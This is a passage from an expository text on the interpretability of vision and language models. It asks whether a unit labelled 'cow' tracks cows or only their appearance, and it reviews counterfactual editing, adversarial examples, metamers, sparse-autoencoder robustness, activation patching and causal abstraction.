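Comparing photographs of cows with other photographs can be misleading, because cows often appear with other things, such as grass. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 whenever a photograph shows grass and 0 otherwise. If 90% of the cow photographs show grass and 20% of the others do, the unit averages 4.5 on the cow photographs and 1.0 on the others, so it looks like a cow detector.

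Now suppose the researcher makes two versions of every photograph, one with a cow and one without, and leaves the grass alone. Both versions produce the same activation, so the difference is zero. This second difference is the causal effect of the concept on the activation. If *C* is whether the picture shows a cow and *a* is the activation,

effect = *E*[*a* | do(*C* = 1)] − *E*[*a* | do(*C* = 0)].

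*E* is the average over photographs. "Do" means that somebody set *C* to that value, rather than selecting photographs that already had it.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, check a neuron's label by using an image generator to remove the labelled object from a photograph and measuring how far the neuron's activation drops. A large drop for a "cow" neuron would rule out the label "grass". However, removing the cow also removes its appearance, so the drop would be just as large for a neuron that tracks only the appearance.

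To test whether a unit tracks cows or only their appearance, the researcher has to keep the cow-shaped patch unchanged and edit the evidence about what the object is. She could add bolts through the hooves and a plinth underneath, so that the photograph shows a fibreglass cow. If this lowers the activation from 8.0 to 3.0, but adding an empty plinth beside a live cow lowers it only to 7.8, the unit responds to more than a cow's shape and colour.

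### How unwanted changes get in

An image generator learns which properties go together, so using it to change one can change others. In the face images of *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), making a person no longer young also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, and tends to add wrinkles and bags under the eyes. A generator used to turn a cow into a horse might also add a saddle.

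Whether the extra changes are a fault depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Ageing does turn hair grey, so to measure the total effect of age on a unit, she should let the hair change too. To measure the direct effect, which is the unit's response to age apart from hair and glasses, she has to hold those fixed. If the total effect is 4.0 and the direct effect is 0.5, most of the unit's response to age depended on hair and glasses.

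Editing can also damage the image. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) warns that unconstrained changes to pixels can introduce noise, artefacts and implausible content. Quality may also vary with the property being edited. The edited faces with grey hair came out worse than others, presumably because the training data was imbalanced. A unit might then respond to the poor quality rather than the hair.

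A sham edit, which removes an irrelevant object, helps measure how much the editing itself changes the activation. Suppose removing the cow lowers the activation from 8.0 to 2.0, and removing a hay bale of about the same size lowers it to 7.1. Up to 0.9 of the 6.0 drop may have come from the editing itself. The researcher should repeat this with several irrelevant objects, since the unit might also respond to hay.

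### Labelling units with generated pairs

In the workshop study *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated counterfactuals lead to better labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv3's activations for computer-generated faces and satellite images, and on a specialised medical model's activations for tissue slides.

Their procedure starts from the unit and not from a property. Let *z* be a model's activations for an image, *v* the unit's direction and *a*(*z*) the strength of that direction in *z*. To give the direction a new strength *a\**, they compute

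*z\** = *z* + (*a\** − *a*(*z*)) *v* / ‖*v*‖².

They do this once with a high target and once with a low one, and a generator produces an image from each result. The two images should differ only in whatever the unit tracks. GPT-4.1, a model that accepts text and images, then compares several pairs and proposes a label for the unit.

To score a label, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 up to 100 new images that activated the unit and 100 that didn't, and asked it which ones fitted the label. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Guessing would score about 50%.

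| Images shown for contrast | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random images with low activation | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Most similar real images | 59.7% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Generated pairs | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Generated pairs helped only with faces, and only slightly. That advantage disappeared when Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, proposed the labels, with generated pairs scoring 64.7% and random images 66.9%. Meissen and colleagues suggest that faces suit the method because many of their properties, such as glasses and hats, are local and removable. It is much less clear what a satellite image of open water should look like with the water removed.

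Most of the face units (281 of 512) never got a label scoring above 75%, with either random images or generated pairs. The researchers also tried the procedure on probes for 14 known properties. With random contrast images, the probe for dark hair got the label "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)", which describes something that accompanies dark hair in these images.

Meissen and colleagues show why a high score can't rule out such mistakes. Suppose a unit tracks one property with an F1 score of *φ*, but someone labels it with another. Let *c* be the probability that either property is present given that the other is. If the unit's errors are unrelated to how the two properties go together, the wrong label applies to about *c* × *φ* of the images that activate the unit, and the unit is active for about *c* × *φ* of the images that fit the label. The wrong label's F1 score is therefore

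F1 ≈ *c* × *φ*.

A score of 0.81 could come from a correct label that fits moderately well, or from a wrong label with *c* = 0.9 and *φ* = 0.9.

For "cow" and "cow-looking thing", *c* is almost 1 in ordinary photographs, so F1 scores, correlation and accuracy can't separate the two labels. Generated pairs probably wouldn't help either. If the generator learned from images in which cows and cow-like appearance always occurred together, strengthening the unit would produce a picture of a cow whether the unit tracked cows or their appearance.

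### Searching for an input

Activation maximisation is a search for the image that excites a unit most. In general form, the algorithm looks for the image *x* that maximises

*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation, *R*(*x*) is a penalty for unrealistic images and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. A second kind of search starts from an existing image *x* and looks for the nearest image *x′* that switches the unit on:

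minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *a*(*x′*) ≥ *t*.

*d* measures the size of the change, and *t* is the activation threshold for firing. To switch the unit off, the algorithm looks for a change that brings the activation below *t* instead. *What is Missing?* (2026) treats both kinds of search as interventions on the input, which puts them in the same causal framework as editing. However, a researcher who edits an image decides beforehand what to change.

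The second search often succeeds with a change too small for people to notice. One such change made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. To see how this can happen, suppose a simplified unit multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by either 0.0001 or −0.0001 and adds up the results. Raising the numbers multiplied by 0.0001 by one step out of 255, and lowering the rest by one step, raises the activation by about 15. Moving each number one step up or down at random typically changes the activation by only 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out.

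Researchers at first blamed the problem on the nonlinear parts of real networks. Buckner (2020) reports in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that they later found networks can behave too linearly for inputs far from the training data.

The penalty *R* strongly affects what activation maximisation finds. Early searches over raw pixels often produced images that people couldn't interpret, so newer methods consider only pictures that an image generator can make. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' method, a language model proposes a concept, a generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation is the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores to propose a better concept, usually for ten rounds. For one neuron, the proposed concept changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

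They tested the resulting labels on 100 neurons in each of several models. For the image classifier ViT-B/16 and for DINOv3, a picture of the labelled concept activated the neuron more than a control picture about 94% of the time. The best of three earlier methods reached 79% and 76% respectively. This is strong evidence that the new labels predict responses to ordinary pictures of the named concept. But a search limited to realistic pictures may find a convincing cow even if some unrecognisable pattern would activate the neuron far more. A researcher should also run a search with a weaker penalty to look for cases where the label "cow" fails.

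### Explanations and adversarial examples

A search for the smallest change can also explain a decision. In 2018 Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed that banks explain a refused loan by stating what would have changed the outcome. An applicant might learn that the bank refused her because she earned £30,000 and would have accepted her at £45,000.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that this is formally the same problem as finding an adversarial example. In both cases, an algorithm looks for the nearest input *x′* that a model *f* puts in a different class:

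minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*, where *y′* ≠ *f*(*x*).

The applicant learns something useful from the result, whereas the altered panda is baffling. Wachter and colleagues suggested that this was because research on adversarial examples used unsuitable measures of distance, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, and because the altered images didn't belong to the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers had fooled classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is as concentrated as a change of income. Adversarial images also still fool classifiers after someone prints and photographs them, so they can occur in the real world.

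Browne and Swift argue that a change explains a model's decision only if the changed property is meaningful to people. People know what income is and how it bears on a loan, but the redness of one pixel has no comparable connection with whether a picture shows a building. An algorithm that changed meaningful properties would therefore produce an explanation. Their hypothetical example is that a picture would have been classified as a car if a "hubcap" neuron's activation had been 0.87 instead of 0.32.

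This argument seems right about explanations, but it can't show which label a unit should have, because the hubcap explanation already assumes a label and is wrong if the neuron responds to any shiny circle. The argument also concerns changes that an algorithm finds by searching the model for a weakness. An edit that a researcher chooses beforehand, such as adding a plinth, is less likely to exploit a quirk of the network. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) draws a related distinction between adversarial counterfactuals, nearly indistinguishable inputs that cause errors, and causal counterfactuals, which rely on a model of how properties affect one another.

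### Bird heads without birds

In an early study, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) used adversarial examples to test labels directly. They altered each of 50,000 photographs in ten ways, each time pushing it towards a class to which the networks had given a very low probability. They then compared the real and altered images that most activated each neuron in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

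On real photographs, one neuron in VGG-16 appeared to detect bird heads. On altered images, it responded to a variety of objects, most of which the network now misclassified as birds, but not to actual birds. Dong and colleagues concluded that such neurons respond to recurring patches that help distinguish one class from another, and don't truly detect objects or their parts.

The experiment shows that the label "bird head" does not predict the neuron's response to these images. The conclusion about what the neuron detects is less secure, because the researchers had optimised the images to make the networks answer "bird", which would tend to activate neurons that help produce that answer. The rest of the network also classified the object as a bird, so the neuron may have misrepresented the object as a bird head. With the cow-shaped mug, similar agreement between a unit and the model's answer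 was evidence that the unit's activation was an error.

The result also counts against the obvious surface label, "looks like a bird's head". The altered images didn't look like birds to people, so this label predicts the responses no better than "bird head" does. A surface label could still be right if the relevant patches contain patterns that people can't see.

### Different images with the same activations

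The bird-head neuron fired when there was no bird. The opposite failure, excessive invariance, occurs when a unit's activation stays the same even though the thing it is supposed to track has changed. A "cow" unit should activate equally for a cow on grass or on sand, but its activation should change if the cow is replaced with a horse or meaningless noise.

To look for this failure, researchers make *model metamers*. A metamer of an image *x* is a different image *x′* that produces nearly the same activations *h* in a chosen layer, so the algorithm minimises

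‖*h*(*x′*) − *h*(*x*)‖².

A metamer matches another image's activations across a whole layer. Matching a single unit would be too easy, because its activation is just one number, which a vast range of images must share. If the match across the layer is exact, every later layer also responds in the same way, and the model gives the same answer.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the main experiment, by Jenelle Feather and colleagues in 2023. They made metamers for more than a dozen vision models and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People could recognise some metamers from early layers. Metamers from deep layers resembled noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. Two models of hearing gave a similar result in a test with 793 words.

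A deep-layer metamer of a cow photograph therefore activates a "cow" unit in that layer about as strongly as the photograph does, although a person sees nothing in it that looks like a cow. For everything after that layer, the metamer works like a perfect decoy, except that a perfect decoy gives the network the same input as the real thing. The metamer's pixels differ from the photograph's and the network has discarded the difference, so another model might be able to tell the two images apart.

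*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes earlier evidence that if other models can recognise a model's metamers (different images that it represents in nearly the same way), people usually can too. This suggests that each model ignores some differences between images that it doesn't need to ignore for its task. Optimising one image for several models, switching between them every few steps, can produce natural-looking metamers even for late layers. The paper reports this for convolutional networks, an older kind of vision model, and extends the analysis to a vision transformer.

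Vision transformers seem to suffer from both failures. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) study cases where two images look identical to people but have very different representations, and cases where unrelated images have the same representation. They find that the effects of an adversarial change are slight in early layers, grow through the network, and are strongest in the middle and late layers. Researchers usually look for units with labels such as "cow" in those later layers.

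### Noise, hidden pattern or artefact

How a feature should be labelled depends partly on whether adversarial changes contain anything that really goes with the object. Adversarial images made for one network often fool others and even lead to the same wrong answers. That would be surprising if the changes exploited noise, as researchers first suspected, with each network having picked up its own accidental patterns from its training photographs.

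Buckner describes stronger evidence from a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, ordinary photographs. Networks trained on images stripped of the patterns that adversarial changes exploit were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks use patterns that predict the class but that people can't see.

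Suppose someone alters thousands of horse photographs so that a classifier classifies them as cows, although people still see horses. They then label the altered photographs "cow" and train a new network on them. If the new network recognises cows in real photographs, the alterations must contain some pattern that photographs of real cows also contain.

Several research groups published comments on the study in the journal *Distill*. According to Buckner, even the sceptical groups replicated and extended the findings. He concludes that noise can't be the whole explanation, although it may play a part.

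People may recognise these patterns to some extent. In a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, people looked at nonsense images and guessed which label a machine had given each one. They did better than chance on most images. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks capture how things look to people but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. This is a version of the surface hypothesis for whole networks. But guessing what a machine would call an image is easier than seeing the thing in it, so the result supports the hypothesis only modestly.

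Buckner argues that a pattern can be predictive without being a property of the thing it predicts. A lens flare helps us work out where the sun was, but the flare was not in the scene, and its shape depends partly on the lens. He also recalls cycling through a German forest where flickering sunlight gave him migraine auras. He had them nowhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but it was not a feature of the forest. Buckner calls such patterns *artefacts*, and proposes that some of the patterns networks rely on may similarly result from how a network processes its input.

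A pattern can be real even if people can't see it, so human perception alone isn't enough to identify artefacts. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to us. What counts as an artefact also depends on our purposes. For example, a film director may want lens flares. Buckner therefore recommends tracing how each kind of pattern arises and checking whether very different networks find it too.

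Suppose our "cow" unit responds to a faint, fine-grained pattern in photographs of cows. If the pattern comes from light scattering off short hair, it is a real sign of cows that people overlook. If it comes from the way the network divides an image into patches, it is an artefact. To find out which, a researcher could photograph the same cow with several cameras and test networks that use patches of different sizes.

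Buckner also suggests asking whether intervening on the pattern changes the thing itself. For example, medicine might stop the migraine aura, but it wouldn't change the forest. He admits that this test may be too strict for some sciences, and it is too strict here because changing the pixels in a photograph of a cow never changes the cow.

Even if the short-hair pattern is a real sign of cows, the unit may not be tracking cows, since the pattern would also appear in a photograph of a cowhide rug. Ilyas's findings therefore don't favour "cow" over "cow look". They do suggest that the look may include patterns only a network can detect, so a person can't always judge whether a decoy has that look.

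### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer for altered images. For each training image *x* with label *y*, an algorithm looks for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the result. In symbols, training chooses the weights *θ* that minimise

*E*[max loss(*θ*, *x′*, *y*)],

where the maximum is over images *x′* within a set distance of *x*. As with the mugs labelled "mug" in training, this strengthens the case for calling any remaining response to such images a mistake.

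Dong and colleagues trained the network with an added term that rewards it for keeping an altered image's activations close to those of the original. Afterwards, the altered images that most activated a neuron resembled the real ones much more closely. In a shorter paper with the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) counted how many neurons matched a labelled object, judging by where in the image each neuron fired.

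| Network | Matched an object in real images | Matched an object in adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% |
| AlexNet, adversarially trained | 16.4% | 11.3% |
| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 33.8% | 6.8% |

Training clearly helped VGG-16 but made little difference to the object neurons in the other two networks. The gains for textures were more consistent. In ResNet-18, the share of neurons that matched a texture in adversarial images rose from 4.3% to 15.0%. Training also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 66.3% to 54.0%. In Feather's experiments, adversarial training improved metamers more than any other change, but people still recognised them less well than the models did.

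These networks are old, and there is less evidence about current ones. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-B/16 further on images with ordinary blur or random noise. They use "adversarial" loosely, since these changes were not optimised. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly affected accuracy on noisy ones, and training on noise didn't help with blur. A model that has learned to cope with one kind of change may therefore still fail with another.

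Gao and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the original and retrained models, and compared the units' activations for clean photographs with those for blurred versions. The two sets of activations were about as similar in the retrained model as in the original, even though the retrained model reached the right answer more often and in an earlier layer. The comparison pooled all the units in one late layer, so it could have missed a large change in a few of them.

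### Small changes to a sentence

When a sparse autoencoder is used, a failure may come from the autoencoder's dictionary rather than the model. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) examined this in three language models in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They replaced or added a single token (a word or part of a word), searching for edits that would change one unit's response or the whole set of active units.

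The researchers succeeded in most of the settings they tried. One token was often enough to replace most of the active units, or to make the set resemble that of an unrelated text. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual units they selected, including some with clear, well-established labels. They generally couldn't switch on the units that were least active to begin with, probably because many of those never respond to anything.

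Li and colleagues also tried ordinary synonyms chosen without any search. These changed about 30% of the active units on average, but switched none of the selected units on or off. A label can therefore be fairly reliable for everyday variations in wording and still fail when somebody tries to defeat it.

The models seemed less affected than the dictionaries. Probes trained on the models' activations could still detect broad properties of the altered texts, such as whether a headline was about business, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that much of the fragility comes from how the autoencoder divides up the model's activity. But a probe for a broad topic can't show whether finer details survived. Changing one word in a short sentence can change its meaning, so some of the changes in the units' responses may have been correct.

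Li and colleagues suggest that researchers could use such tests to filter out unreliable units, and don't regard their results as a reason to reject sparse autoencoders. If an optimised change switches off a "cow" unit, a researcher should check whether the output of a cow probe on the model's own activations has changed too. If the probe still detects the cow, the change may have disrupted the autoencoder's representation of the cow but not the model's.

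## Intervening inside the model

A probe may detect a cow in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene by setting part of the model's activity to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. An intervention can show how a "cow" unit affects the model's answer, but it is less able to show whether the unit tracks cows or things that look like cows.

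### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three criteria for saying that a component represents a property. The component's activity must carry information about the property, the rest of the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Philosophers with different theories of content accept some version of these criteria, and Harding adds a test for each.

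For information, she trains a probe and measures its loss on new inputs. Let *Z* be the property, *h* the activations and *L* the probe's expected loss in bits. Then

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − *L*,

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations. If half the photographs show cows, *H*(*Z*) is one bit, and a loss of 0.1 bits means that the activations provide at least 0.9 bits about cows.

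The second test is less direct, because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways those layers might read them. She considers only fairly simple probes, since a powerful one might compute the property itself. An *ablate* intervention has to make all these probes' predictions of the property less certain. To meet the *control* condition, it also has to leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information about the property.

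In a revised version of the paper, Harding adds that the output must get worse in an expected way. Suppose a language model is completing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, each should get about 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its performance may have suffered, but it still has the information that the subject is singular. A model that has lost information about cows might split its probability between "cow" and "horse", but it shouldn't start answering "boat".

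To test for misrepresentation, Harding uses a *correct* intervention, which moves the probes' predictions towards the true answer and leaves other properties alone. If the output improves as expected, the original activity was misrepresenting the property. For example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. It may be representing "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activity so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

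To apply this to the "cow" unit, the researcher first has to choose a label. If the label is "cow", it doesn't apply to a cow-shaped mug, so the researcher corrects the unit by lowering its activation. If the label is "cow-looking thing", it does apply to the mug, so there is nothing to correct.

### Erasing a property by repeated projection

Iterative null-space projection is a popular way of removing a property from a model's activations. A researcher trains a linear probe with weights *w*, and then removes the part of each activation vector that lies along *w*:

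*h′* = *h* − (*w · h*) *w* / ‖*w*‖².

She trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and continues until linear probes can no longer find the property.

Harding objects that this method may not remove the property completely. A nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover it, so later layers might too. The method may also remove information about other properties, because the deleted directions can carry that as well.

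Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations (3, 4). A cow probe with weights (1, 0) reads 3, and a grass probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) reads 5. Projecting out the cow direction changes the activations to (0, 4), which also lowers the grass reading to 3.2. If the model then stops answering "cow", it may have been relying on the cow information or on the grass information removed along with it.

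In this case a more careful change would work. Moving the activations to (0, 6.25) also sets the cow reading to zero, but leaves the grass reading at 5. To find such changes in general, Harding suggests an algorithm that adjusts the activations in small steps towards the desired reading, with a penalty whenever the probes for other properties change their predictions.

Probes trained on ordinary photographs can't be used to erase "cow" without also erasing "cow-looking thing". Both probes would have received the same label for every photograph, so the same training would give them the same weights, and erasing one property would erase the other equally. Some researchers compare the damage to the model with the damage from erasing the same number of random directions. This shows that the chosen directions matter more than most, but not which of the two properties makes them matter.

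A better remedy, which Harding mentions, is to run the experiment on inputs that have one of the confounded properties but not the other. For the "cow" unit, those inputs are decoys. If one property can't be changed without changing the other, she thinks there may be no fact about which one the component represents.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is the simplest intervention. A researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with the chosen feature's activity set to zero or to its average, and compares the outputs. If a "cow" unit matters for recognising cows, ablating it should reduce accuracy on cows more than on boats.

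Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, show why finding units that predict something isn't enough. They used activations from one layer of AlexNet to predict activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Two versions of the regression did about equally well on 1,000 new images. The researchers then ablated the 1% of that layer's units to which each version gave the most weight, and measured how much accuracy the network lost in each of 1,000 categories. The two patterns of loss correlated at only 0.149.

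For one of the two versions, the worst-affected categories included "trombone" and "balance beam". Photographs in these categories often contain faces, which probably explains why ablating the face area reduced accuracy. An ablation can therefore reduce accuracy for a category because the ablated units respond to something that usually appears with it.

Setting a unit to zero can also put the layer into a state that no real input produces, and the later layers may then behave strangely. Activation patching avoids some of this by using a value from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that knows where landmarks are:

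1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris".
2. Store the activation of one component, such as a layer.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
4. See whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are. Researchers also call this an interchange intervention. The run that supplies the activation is the *source*, and the run that receives it is the *base*.

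A researcher can patch a single direction as well as a whole component. Let *v* be a direction of length 1, and let *h*ₛ and *h*ᵦ be the activations in the source and base runs. The patched activation is

*h*ᵦ + (*v · h*ₛ − *v · h*ᵦ) *v*.

This gives the base run the source's value along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged.

Harding points out that patching assumes the model represented the source input correctly. For example, a researcher might patch in activity from a photograph of a cow to give the model the information "cow". Her assumption is reasonable if the model gave the right answer for the photograph, but choosing a photograph of a cow doesn't guarantee it. She can't make the same assumption when the source is a cow-shaped mug, because she is testing whether the unit represents the mug correctly.

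### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching is most informative when a researcher predicts beforehand what each patch should do. To make these predictions using causal abstraction, she writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the model's behaviour and matches its variables to parts of the network. She then checks whether changing a part affects the model's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's output.

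Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures, such as a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

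- *B*₁ is whether the two shapes are the same.
- *B*₂ is whether the two faces have the same expression.

It answers "yes" when *B*₁ and *B*₂ have the same value.

An *alignment* assigns each variable to a part of the network and gives a rule for translating that part's activations into the variable's values. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, *B*₂ corresponds to two neurons. The numbers *x*₃ and *x*₄ stand for the two expressions. One neuron computes max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), and the other computes max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃). Their activations are equal only when the expressions are the same, so the rule is that equal activations mean "same".

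The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that the alignment covers. *L*ᵢ is the network after intervention *i*, *H*_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching intervention, and *τ* translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as intervening on the algorithm.

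Suppose the base input shows two diamonds and two faces, one smiling and one frowning. The shapes match and the faces don't, so the answer is "no". The source input shows two smiling faces. If the algorithm takes *B*₂ from the source, both pairs count as matching and the answer becomes "yes". Patching the two neurons from the source into the base run should therefore make the network answer "yes" too.

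Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true. For *n* pairs of a base *b*ⱼ and a source *s*ⱼ,

IIA = (1/*n*) Σⱼ **1**[*N*(*b*ⱼ; *A* ← *A*(*s*ⱼ)) = *H*(*b*ⱼ; *V* ← *V*(*s*ⱼ))].

*N* is the network's answer when part *A* takes its value from the source, and *H* is the algorithm's answer when variable *V* takes its value from the source. **1** is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. If they agree on 180 of 200 pairs, the accuracy is 90%.

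Trained networks rarely represent a variable in its own group of neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues trained a network on this task and couldn't match the algorithm's variables to individual neurons. They found a match after rotating the layer's activation space, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions. Researchers often find such directions with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the directions until patching along them has the effect the algorithm predicts.

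### When a causal role gives content

According to Geiger and colleagues, a successful match can justify saying that *B*₂ represents whether the faces have the same expression, because *B*₂ carries that information, the system uses it to answer, and it can be wrong. For example, if both faces are smiling, *B*₁ is correct, and somebody sets *B*₂ to "different", the system will give the wrong answer. The part of a network that plays the same role as *B*₂ can inherit this content.

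The argument assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. Geiger and colleagues say so, and set aside the question of how inputs and outputs get that content. That is sensible in a study of how intermediate states work, but it doesn't settle whether a vision model's "cow" unit represents cows or only their appearance. The unit has the same causal role whether we take the input to represent a cow in a field or a cow-shaped brown patch, but it inherits content about cows in the first case and about the patch in the second.

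It is harder to justify saying that a trained network has made an error than that the algorithm has. Suppose a network matches the algorithm except on one pair of different faces, which puts it into its usual "same" state and makes it give the wrong answer. A second algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, so by that algorithm's standard the network has made no mistake, even though we would naturally say that it has misrepresented the faces. This is the disjunction problem again, with "same, or this particular pair" in place of "cow or mug".

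Geiger and colleagues offer two reasons for preferring the first algorithm. A larger system that includes the network might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. The first algorithm is also simpler, and simpler algorithms may better predict what the network will do next. Both are good reasons for saying that the network made a mistake, but they depend on more than how accurately each algorithm matches the network, and the second algorithm matches it more accurately.

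### What an intervention on the activation leaves out

The relation between a cow and a model's answer has four stages:

world (*W*) → input (*X*) → activation (*A*) → output (*Y*).

Here *W* is whether a cow is present, *X* is the photograph, *A* is the unit's activation and *Y* is the answer. If each stage affects only the next, the probability of a whole sequence is

*P*(*w*) *P*(*x* | *w*) *P*(*a* | *x*) *P*(*y* | *a*).

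When a researcher sets the activation to *a*, she overrides its normal cause, so the third factor drops out:

*P*(*w*, *x*, *y* | do(*A* = *a*)) = *P*(*w*) *P*(*x* | *w*) *P*(*y* | *a*).

The distribution of answers is now *P*(*y* | *a*), whatever was in front of the camera. The experiment measures how the activation affects the answer and provides no evidence about how the world affects the activation. In a real network the photograph also affects the answer through other units, so the distribution becomes *P*(*y* | *a*, *x*), which is still the same whether the photograph shows a cow or a perfect decoy.

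If raising the unit's activation makes the model answer "cow", that is strong evidence that the unit affects the answer. But we would expect the same result whether the unit tracks cows or only their appearance.

Interchange-intervention accuracy has the same limitation when decoys are rare. Suppose two algorithms each answer "cow" if a variable is true, where the variable is "cow" in one and "cow-looking thing" in the other. Their predictions differ only when the source shows a decoy. In the collection of 1,000 photographs with one cow-shaped mug, their accuracies could differ by at most 0.1 percentage points if each photograph was the source equally often.

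Intervening on activations doesn't test whether features of the input data correspond to features of the external world. Interpretability researchers sometimes assume this link. For example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a representation must correspond to "features of the input data (and hence the external world)".

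In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish more clearly between identifying a representation by experiment and interpreting what it means. They argue that researchers could locate and manipulate a representation for which people have no adequate concept. The "cow" unit is a more ordinary case, in which we have both concepts but can't tell from the manipulation which one applies.

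### Patching a cow mug into a plain mug

A researcher can narrow the gap by using a decoy to change the activation and an intervention to see how the later layers use it. This requires a model that answers questions about images, because a classifier's label alone reveals too little about what the later layers have computed. It also requires the cow-shaped mug and the plain mug from a matched set.

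She runs the model on the cow mug and stores the "cow" unit's activation. She then runs it on the plain mug with the unit set to the stored value, and asks the model whether the object is alive, whether it could hold coffee and whether it looks like a cow. The table shows two possible results, with invented probabilities that the model answers yes.

| Activity patched into the run on the plain mug | Alive | Could hold coffee | Looks like a cow |
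|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| From the cow mug, first possible result | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| From the cow mug, second possible result | 2% | 97% | 85% |

Both objects are mugs, so neither is alive and both could hold coffee. If the patch carried only correct information about what kind of thing the cow mug is, it should not change the first two answers. In the first result, the patch makes the later layers treat a mug as an animal, which supports the view that the unit's activity functions as a sign of a cow and that the cow mug activated it in error. In the second result, the later layers use the activity to describe a shape, which supports the label "cow-looking thing".

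The first result isn't conclusive. Things that look like cows are usually alive, so the later layers might receive accurate information about the mug's appearance and wrongly infer from it that the mug is alive. The error would then arise in the later layers, not in the unit. This may not matter to a researcher who relies on Millikan's theory, because the later layers' success depended on a cow being present. On Neander's theory, the unit could still correctly represent the mug's visible features.

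The second result could also mean that the test is too weak. The run on the plain mug still contains activity from the handle and glaze, which may outweigh one "cow" unit. To check, the researcher should patch in the unit's activation from a live cow. If that doesn't raise "alive" either, the unit affects the later layers too little for the test to work. She should also patch in its activation from a second plain mug, which should change nothing, and from a duck-shaped mug.

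A single unit also limits what the experiment can show, because its activation is only one number. Suppose it is 8.0 for a live cow and 6.6 for the cow mug. If a half-hidden cow also produces 6.6, patching from the half-hidden cow and from the cow mug will have exactly the same effect on the later layers.

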